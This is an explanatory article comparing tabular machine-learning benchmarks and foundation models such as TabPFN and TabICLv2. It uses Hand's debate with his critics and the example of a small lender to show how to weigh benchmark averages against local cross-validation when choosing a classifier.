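The comparison covered 11 methods. Eight were traditional: a linear model, two kinds of forest, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, and the neural networks RealMLP and TabM. Each of these was tested with default settings, after tuning over 25 random configurations, and with post-hoc ensembling. The three foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) were tested only with default settings. The traditional methods might have improved further with a larger search, such as the 200 configurations TabArena allowed.

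Over all datasets, the RealMLP ensemble had the highest Elo rating (1283), followed by TabPFN-2.6 (1224), TabM (1212), CatBoost (1208) and TabICLv2 (1205). The leader depended on the kind of dataset:

| Datasets | Number | Best mean rank | Pairs of entries that differ significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 103 | TabICLv2 | 75.5% |
| Temporal split | 21 | RealMLP | 43.9% |
| Grouped split | 18 | RealMLP | 5.1% |
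| 100 to 1,000 training rows | 52 | TabICLv2 | 46.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 38 | TabPFN-2.6 | 61.0% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 30 | RealMLP | 55.8% |
| More than 100,000 | 22 | RealMLP | 55.8% |

RealMLP already led between 10,000 and 100,000 rows, but the foundation models were still competitive there. On a scale from 0 for the best entry on a dataset to 1 for the worst, the foundation models' average error was 0.18, 0.14 and 0.21 in the three smaller size groups, differences that could be due to chance. Above 100,000 rows it rose to 0.53. TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT did not run on tables that large and received the score of a default random forest, which probably explains part of the rise. But TabICLv2 and the newer TabPFN-3 did run on them, and both fell far behind.

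RealMLP's first place on grouped data is weak evidence, since only 18 of the 351 pairs of entries differed significantly. The small number of grouped datasets can't fully explain this, because there were almost as few temporal datasets and far more pairs differed significantly on them. The ranking of the methods probably varies more across grouped datasets than across temporal ones.

These categories overlap. Of the temporal datasets, 57% have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the rest. To separate the effects, Purucker and colleagues took the rank of the best foundation model on each dataset, out of 28 entries including TabPFN-3, and fitted a regression on the dataset's properties. A positive number means that the foundation models lost places:

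| Property | Places lost, property considered alone | Places lost, allowing for the others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 training rows | 9.3 | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 |
| Grouped split | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.2 to 8.7 |
| A column with more than 50 categories | 4.2 | 1.9 | −1.0 to 4.7 |
| Temporal split | 3.8 | 0.2 | −2.8 to 3.1 |
| More than 100 columns | 2.4 | −0.6 | −2.3 to 1.1 |

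Only size and grouping were significant in the joint analysis, but temporal splits may still hurt foundation models. Twelve of the 21 temporal datasets are also large, which leaves only nine for estimating the effect of time alone, and the interval still includes a loss of three places.

BeyondArena also includes 20 new datasets that fall within TabArena's scope, with random splits and 500 to 250,000 rows. The foundation models dominated on the 49 datasets that BeyondArena took from TabArena, but RealMLP beat them on the 20 new ones, while the ratings of the other methods stayed about the same. This comparison comes close to testing whether developers have fitted foundation models to TabArena, but it isn't a clean test because several of the new tables are larger and wider and have columns with many categories. Purucker and colleagues attribute the foundation models' drop to these differences.

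Four of the ten authors work for Prior Labs, so the results on large and grouped data go against their employer's interest. Another author helped develop RealMLP, which came first.

### How far TabPFN-3.5 closed the gap

In response, Prior Labs adjusted its synthetic tables to include some whose test rows come from a group absent from the training rows. *TabPFN-3.5* reports that the model, released in September 2026, ranked first on BeyondArena overall and improved on TabPFN-3 for every kind of dataset. Tuned and ensembled neural networks still led on grouped, temporal and large data, but on tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of them on grouped and temporal data. This fits the earlier finding that size explains most of the temporal gap.

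Part of the improvement on grouped data came from a change in the input. BeyondArena normally deletes the column that identifies the group, such as the hospital's name. Tuned methods still benefit from the grouping, because their validation splits keep each group together. A foundation model has no validation step, so without that column it can't tell which training rows belong together. The Prior Labs team therefore left the column in for tasks where rows in the same group can have different labels. These are the Elo ratings on grouped datasets:

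| Grouped datasets | TabPFN-3 without the column | TabPFN-3.5 without it | TabPFN-3.5 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 rows | 1139 | 1240 | 1288 |
| All sizes | 1078 | 1187 | 1267 |

The column accounts for about a third of the total gain on the smaller tables and about two fifths on all tables. It also moved TabPFN-3.5 from sixth to first on the smaller tables and from ninth to fourth on all tables. Using the column is reasonable, since a practitioner would normally have it. But the team chose how to present it to each model by testing several ways on the benchmark itself. They also gave it to rival methods only at default settings, so tuned versions might have gained too.

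### One field: 94 biomedical datasets

A general ranking could also fail within a particular field. Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026), in *TabBioMed*, compared 23 methods on 94 public datasets from health records, drug discovery, genetics and related areas. Where a dataset required it, they kept related rows together, such as repeated measurements of a patient or molecules with the same core structure. Twenty-one of the methods could handle every type of task. These are some of their results:

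| Method | Mean rank of 21 | Seconds to predict 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 8.0 | 24 |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 (foundation model) | 8.0 | 76 |
| TabM (neural network) | 8.2 | 0.4 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| CatBoost | 9.1 | 0.05 |
| LightGBM | 10.0 | 0.02 |
| Support vector machine | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| Ridge regression (linear) | 11.2 | 0.003 |
| Random forest | 11.6 | 0.1 |
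| Single decision tree | 18.8 | 0.002 |

Foundation models and the best neural networks again rank slightly ahead of boosted trees, but the random forest ranks below a support vector machine and ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small. On BeyondArena, by contrast, even a tuned and ensembled linear model was 73 Elo points behind the equivalent random forest. A likely reason for the difference is that many biomedical tables have thousands of columns and few rows. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found that the simple methods became more competitive as the ratio of columns to rows increased.

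At least one foundation model reached the top five on 88 of the 94 datasets, while at least one tree-based method did on 57. There were six tree-based methods and only five foundation models, so the number of methods entered doesn't explain the difference. If each dataset's ranking were random, a foundation model would reach the top five on about 74 datasets and a tree-based method on about 80.

The evidence for any single winner is much weaker. The ten methods with the best mean ranks did not differ significantly from one another. TabICLv2 had the best mean rank, TabDPT the best average score and RealTabPFN-2.5 the highest Elo rating. The two TabPFN models each lacked results on 10 or 11 datasets. Missing runs were more common for foundation models on larger tables with many columns, but the same nine methods led on the 79 datasets with complete results.

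Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues warn that public datasets may not represent rare diseases, neglected groups of patients, the way a particular hospital processes its data, or predictions about later patients. The results also depend on how molecules and genomes were encoded as columns, and a different encoding could change the ranking. They add that a high score does not show that a model is safe for clinical use. The study lacks the newest foundation models, such as TabPFN-3.5. Four of its authors helped create iLTM, which came seventh.

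### Hand's argument: are the gains real?

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that newer classifiers improve only slightly on simple ones, and that problems benchmark studies ignore often cancel the improvement in practice. If he is right, the lender could choose a simple linear method and ignore the leaderboards. The journal also published replies to the article, and the 2026 studies now make it possible to check some of its premises.

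To show that the gains are small, Hand picked ten datasets at random and looked up the lowest error rate he could find for each. He compared it with linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that separates classes by a weighted sum of the features. He then calculated how much of the possible improvement over always guessing the commonest class the linear method achieved:

(error of guessing − error of linear method) / (error of guessing − lowest error).

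On image segmentation, guessing was wrong in 76% of cases, the linear method in 8.3% and the best method in 1.4%. The linear method therefore achieved 91% of the best method's improvement over guessing. It achieved at least 85% on all ten datasets.

Friedman (2006) replied in *Comment* that the linear method made nearly six times as many errors as the best method on those images, and at least 45% more on six of the ten datasets. He pointed out that if a program misreads twice as many postcodes, the post office pays twice as much to deal with the misdirected mail. The lowest published error rates are partly luck, as Friedman acknowledged, so the true ratios are probably smaller. But where costs are proportional to errors, his ratios are more relevant than Hand's percentages.

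BeyondArena supports Friedman on linear models and Hand on the top methods. The best entry's error was on average 26% lower than that of the tuned and ensembled linear model, 12.4% lower than CatBoost's, 10.3% lower than RealMLP's and 9.6% lower than TabPFN-2.6's. On average, then, these last three methods are substantially better than a linear model and differ little from one another.

Hand's next premise is that populations drift. He trained a decision tree and a linear discriminant on 2,500 early customers from a British bank's records of personal loans made between 1993 and 1997, then tested both on later customers, up to the 60,000th. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so by the time the bank knew how its training customers had turned out, it would have been considering roughly its 40,000th applicant. The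 tree would therefore have entered service just as its advantage was disappearing. Hand's explanation is that simple methods capture the main differences between good and bad customers, which last, while complex methods also fit details that soon change.

This evidence comes from one bank and one rather weak complex method. Another commentator, Stine, wrote in *Comment* that he had expected many more examples of complex models failing. Friedman doubted that older methods resist drift better, because nearly all modern ones have a setting that limits how closely they fit the training data. He advised that when drift is likely, this limit should be stronger than cross-validation suggests.

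On BeyondArena's temporal datasets, a tuned ensemble of neural networks had the best mean rank, and 44% of the pairs of methods differed significantly. This suggests that drift does not usually eliminate the differences between methods. However, most of these datasets involve predicting days or months ahead, and the training data run up to the cut-off date. BeyondArena therefore hardly tests Hand's case of a lender that waits two years for its labels.

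Training cases can differ from future ones even without drift. Patients at one hospital differ from those at another, and a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. Hand expected small differences between classifiers to mean little in such situations. The grouped results are consistent with this, since few pairs differed significantly, but 18 datasets are too few to be conclusive. No public suite can test the lender's problem directly, because nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

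Labels can also be wrong. Hand considered what happens if a share *δ* of each class carries the other class's label. If an applicant's true probability of default is *p*, a model that fits these labels perfectly will report

(1 − *δ*)*p* + *δ*(1 − *p*).

Wrong labels pull every probability towards 50%, which changes no decisions if the cut-off is 50%. But if a default costs a lender five times as much as turning away a good customer, the lender should decline anyone whose risk is above 16.7%. With 5% of labels wrong, an applicant whose true risk is 14% appears to have a risk of 17.6%, and the lender wrongly declines the loan.

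Hand added that wrong labels make the boundary between the classes harder to estimate, which favours simple models. Friedman answered that a few mislabelled cases can badly distort linear discriminant analysis, while logistic regression should still work fairly well. Neither BeyondArena nor *TabBioMed* measured the effect of label errors. In experiments in 2000, Dietterich found that label errors hurt boosting much more than bagging, although both combine many trees. A method's complexity alone therefore doesn't determine how much label errors affect it.

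Even correct labels can become outdated. For example, a bank might change its definition of default from three months of missed payments to four. Friedman's remedy is to keep the original payment records and retrain the model.

Hand's last premise is that researchers often score classifiers by a measure that doesn't match the costs of errors in practice. Most comparisons at the time used the plain error rate. Friedman agreed with the criticism but thought that addressing it could favour newer methods, since they may estimate probabilities much better than older ones even when the error rates are similar. *Elaboration on Two Points* (Holte, 2006) describes a way to compare classifiers when the costs and class proportions are unknown. Holte considered this an important exception to Hand's argument rather than a refutation.

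The newer studies suggest that the choice of measure affects the top places more than the general order. In *TabBioMed*, ROC AUC and a similar measure that concentrates on the rarer class gave nearly the same rankings, but RealTabPFN-2.5 led on ROC AUC while TabICLv2 ranked above it on log-loss. On BeyondArena's datasets with more than two classes, adjusting the trained models' probabilities to match observed frequencies improved the log-loss of most methods, especially the tree-based ones, and changed some rankings. Only TabPFN-2.6 and RealMLP had worse log-loss after the adjustment.

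In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) agreed with Friedman that classification had advanced substantially. He also accepted that methods exist for handling drift, biased samples and unknown costs, but asked how often anyone builds them into a classifier.

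## Choosing by the properties of the dataset

A benchmark study could be more useful to the lender if it showed which classifiers suit which kinds of data. For example, random forests did better against logistic regression on wide tables, and foundation models fell behind on very large ones. With enough reliable patterns like these, the lender could measure a few properties of its loan table and look up the right classifier without training any. Researchers have sought such rules for 50 years, but the rules have rarely beaten simple guesses in recent tests.

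### Rice's problem

John Rice set out the general problem of choosing an algorithm in 1976, originally for programs that solve differential equations. It has four parts: a set of problems, measurable features of each problem, a set of algorithms, and a measure of performance. For a dataset *x* with features *f*(*x*), the task is to find a rule *S* such that the algorithm it picks, *S*(*f*(*x*)), performs as well as possible on *x*. Because the rule uses only the features, it must choose wrongly for at least one of any two datasets that have the same features but different best classifiers.

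For classification, the features are measurable properties of a whole dataset, called metafeatures. McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, used a library that offers 965 of them. Some are counts of rows, columns or classes. Some describe distributions, such as how skewed (lopsided) the columns are or how evenly the cases are spread over the classes. Others are properties of a model fitted to the data, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree. Landmarking metafeatures are the scores of a quick classifier, such as nearest neighbours, on a sample of the rows.

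Meta-learning treats the search for a rule for choosing a classifier as another prediction problem, in which each dataset is one case. These five rows come from McElfresh and colleagues' results. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a data column's distribution are, and the fourth column of the table gives the standard deviation of kurtosis across the dataset's columns.

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | Spread of kurtosis | Best classifier |
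|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 21 | 1.9 | ResNet (neural network) |
| Australian credit | 690 | 15 | 2.0 | CatBoost |
| Vehicle | 846 | 19 | 15.2 | TabPFN |
| Higgs | 98,050 | 29 | 15.5 | ResNet |
| Electricity | 45,312 | 9 | 2,693.5 | LightGBM |

Researchers train a classifier, called the meta-learner, to predict the last column from the others, then give it the metafeatures of a new dataset. This is difficult for cases like the two credit datasets, which have similar metafeatures and come from the same field but have different best classifiers. More metafeatures might separate them, but each dataset still supplies only one training example. *LLM-Driven Performance-Space Augmentation for Meta-Learning-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) points out that this leaves the meta-learner with very few examples. With 965 metafeatures and 176 datasets, some metafeatures will correlate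 with the best classifier by chance.

### Maps of datasets

Instance space analysis turns the same information into a map. *Instance spaces for machine learning classification* (Muñoz, Villanova and colleagues, 2017) uses it to examine the UCI datasets. Researchers compute the metafeatures of each dataset and run several classifiers on it (ten in this study). They keep the metafeatures related to how difficult the datasets are for particular classifiers, then combine these into two weighted sums, which give each dataset a position on a plane. They then colour the points by one classifier's scores. The region where that classifier does well is called its footprint.

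*Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) explains that the map also shows how varied a suite is, because empty regions stand for kinds of data that the suite lacks. *Features for the 0-1 knapsack problem based on inclusionwise maximal solutions* (2022) applies the method to a packing problem. Two collections of test problems fell almost entirely in separate parts of the map, so results on one would have been poor evidence about the other.

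According to MATILDA's *Learning and Model Fitting*, a page by the team behind the software for these maps, the UCI and OpenML datasets aren't diverse enough to analyse the classifiers' strengths and weaknesses. Muñoz and Smith-Miles add in *Generating custom classification datasets by targeting the instance space* that most UCI datasets aren't challenging enough to expose weaknesses unique to one algorithm, and they generate artificial datasets for chosen positions on the map. These datasets can reveal a weakness, but they don't show that real data of that kind exist. A footprint also summarises only the datasets already tested. Two datasets can be close together on the map and still differ in a property that the two weighted sums leave out.

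### TabZilla and OmniTabBench

McElfresh and colleagues compared 19 methods on 176 classification datasets, of which the 36 hardest became the TabZilla suite. They looked for metafeatures that correlated with the gap in log-loss between the best neural network, leaving out TabPFN, and the best boosted-tree program on each dataset. The logarithm of the number of rows had a correlation of 0.63 with this gap, with trees doing better relative to neural networks on larger datasets. Trees also did relatively better on "irregular" datasets, which have skewed or heavy-tailed columns. But on about a third of the datasets, trying 30 hyperparameter settings for CatBoost improved performance more than choosing the better of the two families at default settings.

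The finding about size has not held up in later comparisons. On BeyondArena, the neural network RealMLP had the best mean rank on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. In the much bigger OmniTabBench collection, neural networks also won on larger datasets than trees did. Jiang and colleagues compared the best score from each family on the 1,815 datasets that TabPFN could handle:

| Winner | Share of datasets won | Average rows | Categorical columns | Average skewness of columns |
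|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 34.5% | 2,773 | 37% | 0.63 |
| Neural networks | 33.9% | 8,260 | 57% | 0.65 |
| Boosted trees | 31.6% | 6,144 | 44% | 0.80 |

TabPFN's wins came on smaller datasets, and neural networks' wins came on larger ones with more categorical columns. Trees won on datasets with more skewed columns. All these differences were significant at the 0.1% level. Jiang and colleagues also write that trees won on datasets with significantly higher kurtosis, but their tests don't support this (*p* = 0.76 against neural networks and 0.09 against TabPFN).

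### Why the averages are a weak guide

The near-tie in win shares depends on how many models each family included. There were four neural networks, three boosted-tree programs and one TabPFN, and each family got the score of whichever model did best on the test data. If all eight models had been equally good and their scores independent, neural networks would have won 50% of the datasets, trees 37.5% and TabPFN 12.5%. TabPFN won almost three times that share, so it was probably much stronger than the near-tie implies. The real advantage of a larger family is somewhat smaller than this calculation gives, because the scores of related models are not independent, as with several variants of one method.

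All models ran with default or standard settings. Light tuning often matters more than the choice of model family, so tuning could have changed the winner on many datasets. Jiang and colleagues also used a single split into 80% training and 20% test data. A dataset of 500 rows then has 100 test cases, so the best score among eight models can easily be due to luck.

Jiang and colleagues' explanation of the skewness result also has a problem. They argue that a few extreme values hardly affect trees, because trees split a column by the order of its values. But before training any model, the researchers clipped the extreme values of most numerical columns and applied a quantile transform, which replaces values by their relative position in the column. The neural networks therefore received columns with most of the skew removed. McElfresh and colleagues tested a quantile transform on TabZilla,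 and it didn't help the better neural networks either. ResNet's mean rank was 9.9 without it and 10.4 with it. Trees may do better on skewed datasets, but the reason is probably something else that tends to accompany skewed columns.

Even a real difference between group averages may be of little use for prediction. Trees won about 574 of the 1,815 datasets and neural networks about 615. With groups this large, a difference in average skewness of only 0.19 standard deviations would be significant at the 0.1% level. If skewness were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, someone who guessed the winner from it would be right about 54% of the time. (The actual differences may be larger, since Jiang and colleagues don't report the spread within each group.)

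### The test a selection rule has to pass

Researchers should judge a rule by its regret on datasets that were not used to build it. Regret is the performance lost by using the chosen classifier instead of the best available one. Researchers can set one dataset aside, build the rule from the others, apply it to the dataset they set aside and record the regret, then repeat this for every dataset. They should compare the average regret with that of two simpler strategies: using the same default classifier every time, and cross-validating a few candidates on the new data.

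Counting how often the rule picks the better classifier isn't enough, because the count, like a win rate, leaves out the size of the gaps. In the earlier example of five datasets, A won three times by one point and B won twice by five. Always picking A is right more often, but its average regret is 2 points, against 0.6 for always picking B.

A rule for choosing between families must be compared with a default, because it can look accurate when one family usually wins. McElfresh and colleagues predicted whether the best neural network would beat the best boosted-tree program on held-out datasets. Single decision trees predicted correctly 54% to 68% of the time, and XGBoost 74%. But they don't report how often always guessing the same family would have been right. Boosted trees had the better log-loss on average, so always guessing boosted trees might have come close to 74%. Painsky's method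 is a more refined baseline of this kind, because it estimates each classifier's chance of winning but gives the same estimates for every new dataset.

Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, included such a baseline. They used TabArena's 51 datasets and picked each family's representative by validation error, which avoids choosing it with hindsight. TabPFN-2.6 served as the meta-learner. It predicted which side would do better on each dataset from the results on the other 50:

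| Question | Always guess the usual winner | Five basic properties | 277 metafeatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation models or other methods? | 78.4% | 80.4% | 76.5% |
| Neural networks or trees? | 54.9% | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| TabICLv2 or TabPFN-2.6? | 51.0% | 45.1% | 45.1% |

The five basic properties are the numbers of rows and columns, their ratio, and the shares of categorical columns and missing values. Using them improved the result in only one case, from 78.4% to 80.4%, a difference of one dataset. With 51 datasets, the figures are uncertain by plus or minus 10 to 14 points, so the study could have missed a moderately useful rule. Herre and colleagues acknowledge that there may be too few datasets to find stable patterns.

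One metafeature, which measures how well a typical column can be predicted from another, did much better on the last question. Used alone, it gave the right answer on 76.5% of the datasets. That figure is probably too high, because Herre and colleagues chose the metafeature using all 51 datasets, including the ones it then predicted. But an experiment supports the pattern. When they added many columns of independent noise to an artificial task, TabICLv2's performance fell more than TabPFN-2.6's, and most of the gap closed when they made the noise columns near-copies of one another.

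Another metafeature correlated equally strongly with the gap between foundation models and other methods, and the correlation remained significant after correction for the number of metafeatures tested. But choosing between the two groups by this metafeature gave the better one on only 76.5% of the datasets, less often than the simple guess. In *Beyond IID*, the link between columns with many categories and boosted trees beating foundation models was no longer significant after controlling for dataset size.

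Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared methods whose workings people can inspect, such as small decision trees and linear models. They trained a random forest to predict the difference in score between each pair of methods from metafeatures, which are measured properties of a dataset. For nearly all pairs, these predictions were more accurate than the average difference on 137 regression datasets, but they rarely were on 79 two-class datasets. One reason may be that the methods differed more clearly in regression, whereas most of them performed about equally well in classification.

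### Metafeatures in automated systems

Auto-sklearn is a program that automatically searches for a good classifier and settings. Its first version compares a new dataset with 140 earlier ones on 38 metafeatures, then starts its search with whatever worked best on the most similar ones. *AutoMLBench* (2022) ran it with and without this step on 100 datasets, and average performance was very similar at all four time limits. The metafeatures seem to have added little once the program could test candidates on the new dataset itself.

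The developers later dropped the step, and version 2 starts with the same fixed list of candidates for every dataset, according to *AMLB* (2022). They built the new system using 208 datasets and tested it on 39 others. *Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (2020) reports a lower loss after 10 minutes than the old version reached after 60. The developers changed several other things too, so the improvement can't be attributed to the fixed list alone. They also kept a learned rule for choosing how to evaluate the candidates, and this rule contributed more than any other part they tested.

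A study of recommender systems is one of the few to report how much performance a selector leaves on the table. *Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems via Meta-Learning on Algorithm Characteristics* (2025) chooses an algorithm for each user instead of each dataset, and scores the resulting top-ten lists from 0 to 1:

| Choice of algorithm | Average score | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Single best algorithm for each dataset | 0.131 | 0.151 |
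| Selector using properties of the user | 0.135 | 0.147 |
| Selector that also uses properties of the algorithms | 0.147 | 0.135 |
| Best algorithm for each user, chosen with hindsight | 0.282 | 0 |

The better selector closed about a tenth of the gap between always using the single best algorithm and picking the best one in each case with hindsight. Part of that gap is luck that no selector could predict, just as the best of 179 scores in the 2014 study was too high a standard. The selector's result is also only a rough guide to choosing classifiers for tabular data.

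None of these studies compares the regret of a metafeature rule with that of both a default classifier and cross-validation. Wainer and Cawley's experiment compared only the last two, and cross-validating 12 methods did better than always using a random forest. A metafeature rule would be faster, because it doesn't require training the candidates. But landmarking already involves running a quick classifier on the new data, and if the lender has time for that, it probably also has time to run a few serious candidates on 1,000 loans.

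### When one dataset grows

Comparing large datasets with small ones doesn't isolate the effect of size, because they differ in other ways too. A learning curve does so more directly, by training the same classifier on growing parts of one dataset. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, had 127 graduate students do this for six families of methods on 18 datasets, with three datasets per student. They kept the settings fixed, trained on between 1% and 100% of the training rows, and always tested on the same cases. Ding then fitted the formula

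error = *a* × *N*^(−*b*) + *c*,

where *N* is the number of training rows, *b* reflects how quickly the error falls and *c* is the level it approaches with unlimited data. With all the training data, boosting was best on 50% of the datasets and random forest on 33%.

The order can be different with less data. For a dataset of online shoppers, Ding's fitted curves give these values of ROC AUC:

| Training rows | Boosting | Random forest | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
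|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.830 | 0.848 | 0.733 | 0.800 |
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.844 |
| 9,864 (all) | 0.928 | 0.917 | 0.886 | 0.869 |

Boosting overtakes the random forest at roughly 300 rows, and logistic regression moves from last place to third by 1,000. On a census income dataset, boosting matches the forest at about 370 rows and leads above that. This was almost the smallest size tested, so the forest's lead at smaller sizes is an extrapolation. Across all 18 datasets, error fell faster for boosting (*b* of about 0.56) than for random forests (0.29), so it is plausible that boosting also overtakes the forest on other datasets as rows are added.

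Three hundred rows is not a general threshold, however. The forest's lead at 100 rows is small, and the students' results differed most at small sizes, even though the students all followed the same instructions and used the same random seed. Tuning at each size could move the crossing or remove it, and the study included no foundation models. The lender, with 600 training loans, could plot its own curves by training each candidate on 100, 200, 400 and 600 of them. If two curves are converging, the lender should repeat the comparison when it has more loans.

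## Using benchmark evidence to choose a classifier

The lender could choose a classifier in three ways. It could adopt the one at the top of a leaderboard, ignore leaderboards and use its own loans to test every classifier it can run, or take a short list from the leaderboards and test only those classifiers on its loans.

Adopting the classifier with the best benchmark average makes most sense when the lender has little data. An average over 51 datasets uses far more test cases than the lender has, and luck on the lender's few loans can't affect the choice. But results vary between datasets, so a classifier with a clear average lead can easily be the worse one for the lender's loans.

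The strongest argument for testing every candidate method locally is that the lender's loans come from the right population, no developer has fitted a method to them, and the lender can weight errors by what they cost it. Wainer and Cawley's experiment also supports local testing, because using cross-validation to choose among 12 methods did better than always using random forest. But each added candidate makes it more likely that some method will score well by luck.

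Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, used stored results from seven large tuning studies to measure how much such luck reduces the gains from tuning. They call it overtuning when a search drops a good setting for one that has a better validation score but does worse on new data. Suppose that the default setting has a true error of 20%, and the search finds a setting with 18% but then moves to one with 19%. Half of the possible gain is lost. Among runs in which tuning found a real improvement, about 60% lost none of it, but about 10% lost all of it and ended with a setting worse than the default or the first one tried. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning offered almost no improvement to lose. Schneider and colleagues are most concerned about overtuning on small datasets.

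*Beyond IID* reports that, on tables with fewer than 500 training rows, repeating five-fold cross-validation five times gave better test results than running eight-fold cross-validation once.

With a short list, fewer methods have a chance to come out ahead by luck, and the lender can still choose among them using its own data. The list should include different kinds of method. Foundation models were significantly better than everything else on half of BeyondArena's datasets and level with the best on another fifth, so a list of only foundation models would have missed the best method on about 30%.

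### What 200 loans can show

Suppose the lender has narrowed its short list to A and B, and compares them on 200 loans that it used for neither training nor tuning. It keeps a separate test set for the final score. The two classifiers disagree on 20 loans, and B is right on 12 of them, so B leads by four loans, or 2 percentage points. The standard error of this lead is about √20/200, or 2.2 points, which is larger than the lead itself. Even if A were truly one point better, B would lead in about a quarter of such tests.

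From these loans alone, the chance that A is really the better classifier is about 19%. But the lender also has benchmark evidence. Say that A leads by 1 point on average, and that its true lead varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 4 points. The lender can combine the two sources by giving its own result the weight

spread² / (spread² + standard error²) = 16 / (16 + 5) = 0.76

and the benchmark average the remaining 0.24. B's estimated lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.3, and the chance that A is better rises to about 26%. The lender should still prefer B, with less confidence.

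The result depends heavily on the spread. Two programs for boosted trees might differ by nearly the same amount on every dataset, and then the benchmark average deserves much more weight. These are the chances that A is better, if B has the same 2-point lead in each test:

| Loans in the local test | Local test alone | With benchmark, spread of 4 points | With benchmark, spread of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
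| 200 | 19% | 26% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 4% |

With 200 loans and a small spread, the lender should choose A even though B did better on the lender's own data. With 2,000 loans, the lender should follow its local result in both cases.

Cross-validation gives a more precise comparison because it tests on more of the loans, but the usual formula ignores the correlation between the results and so exaggerates the precision. Corani and colleagues describe a standard correction, which sets the correlation *ρ* to 1/*k* for *k*-fold cross-validation and calculates the standard error from *n* results with standard deviation *s* as

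*s* × √(1/*n* + *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)).

For ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation, the corrected standard error is 3.5 times the uncorrected one. A lender that skipped the correction would give its own test far too much weight.

### Does the benchmark match the task?

The benchmark average deserves its weight only if the tested datasets resemble the new one. Five properties are easy to check:

| Property | Question for the practitioner | TabArena | BeyondArena |
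|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Will new cases come from a later time or from new places? | Random only | Random, temporal and grouped |
| Training rows | Is the table within the tested range? | 500 to 250,000 | 100 to 1 million |
| Metric | Does the score reflect the decision? | ROC AUC for two classes, log-loss for more | The same |
| Feature types | Does the table have text, or columns with many categories? | Included, but not a focus | Separate results for each |
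| Tuning budget | How many configurations can the practitioner try? | 200, plus the default | 25, plus the default |

Few benchmark suites match a user's problem in every respect. The lender has a small table and needs a temporal split, but most of BeyondArena's temporal datasets are very large. Size affected the ranking on BeyondArena more clearly than time did, so the lender should look first at results for small tables.

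A mismatch in the metric is easier to fix. Erickson and colleagues saved the test predictions of every model in TabArena. A lender for whom a default costs five times as much as a lost customer could rescore those predictions using its own costs and rank the models by the results.

For text columns, the encoding matters as well as the classifier. *Beyond IID* reports that for texts averaging more than 50 characters, a classical encoding based on word frequencies usually gave better predictions than one from a large language model, although the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed between the two. A practitioner with long customer comments could therefore use the published ranking but should try both encodings.

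If the mismatch is serious and the lender can't correct for it, the lender should assume a wider spread, which gives the benchmark average less weight in the formula.

### Portfolios and automated systems

Programs can also draw up the short list. Salinas and Erickson (2023), in *TabRepo*, stored the predictions of 1,310 configurations on 200 datasets and used them to build a portfolio, a list of configurations to try on any new dataset. Their procedure starts with the configuration that has the lowest average error. It then repeatedly adds whichever one most reduces the average error of the best configuration on the list. With three configurations and four datasets, the error rates might look like this (invented, in per cent):

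| Configuration | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 12 | 20 | 22 | 16.0 |
| Q | 11 | 13 | 19 | 23 | 16.5 |
| R | 18 | 20 | 14 | 16 | 17.0 |

P enters first. Q has the next-best average, but adding it would lower the error only to 15.75, because Q does well on the same datasets as P. Adding R lowers the error to 13, so R enters second despite having the worst average. Choosing the top two classifiers on a leaderboard would have given P and Q.

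Salinas and Erickson tested the procedure by leaving out one dataset at a time and building the portfolio from the others. On their scale, 0 is the best score on a dataset and 1 is the median score. Each strategy had a limit of four hours:

| Strategy | Average error | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, several configurations combined | 0.365 | 105 |
| AutoGluon | 0.389 | 93 |
| Portfolio, best configuration in cross-validation | 0.434 | 105 |
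| CatBoost, tuned | 0.534 | 151 |
| CatBoost, default | 0.586 | 8 |

CatBoost was the strongest single method in the study, so the table compares using it alone with testing a short list of configurations. The short list performed better and took less time than tuning CatBoost. Three configurations were enough to beat every automated system except AutoGluon, and 15 beat AutoGluon too, though the difference between the full portfolio and AutoGluon was not statistically significant. The datasets are a weak point because TabArena's curators later accepted only 19 of the 200, and leaving out one dataset doesn't remove its near-copies from the rest.

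AutoGluon adopted the learned portfolio as its default in version 1.0. According to the *Version 1.4.0* release notes, its strongest preset later used a portfolio with foundation models for tables of up to 30,000 rows and an older portfolio for larger ones. *Version 1.5.0* replaced both with one fixed portfolio for all datasets and gained 60 Elo points on TabArena. The developers also made other changes, but no longer choosing the portfolio by table size evidently did not do much harm.

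Combining different methods can do better than choosing one. Erickson and colleagues built a portfolio of 200 configurations from all the methods in TabArena, again leaving out the dataset under test, and combined their predictions by post-hoc ensembling. This ensemble beat every individual method, even when that method was tuned and ensembled, and also beat the version of AutoGluon available at the time. The methods with the best ranks didn't always get the most weight. Erickson and colleagues suspect that the selection favoured methods that had overfitted the validation data, so the weights are a poor guide to which methods matter.

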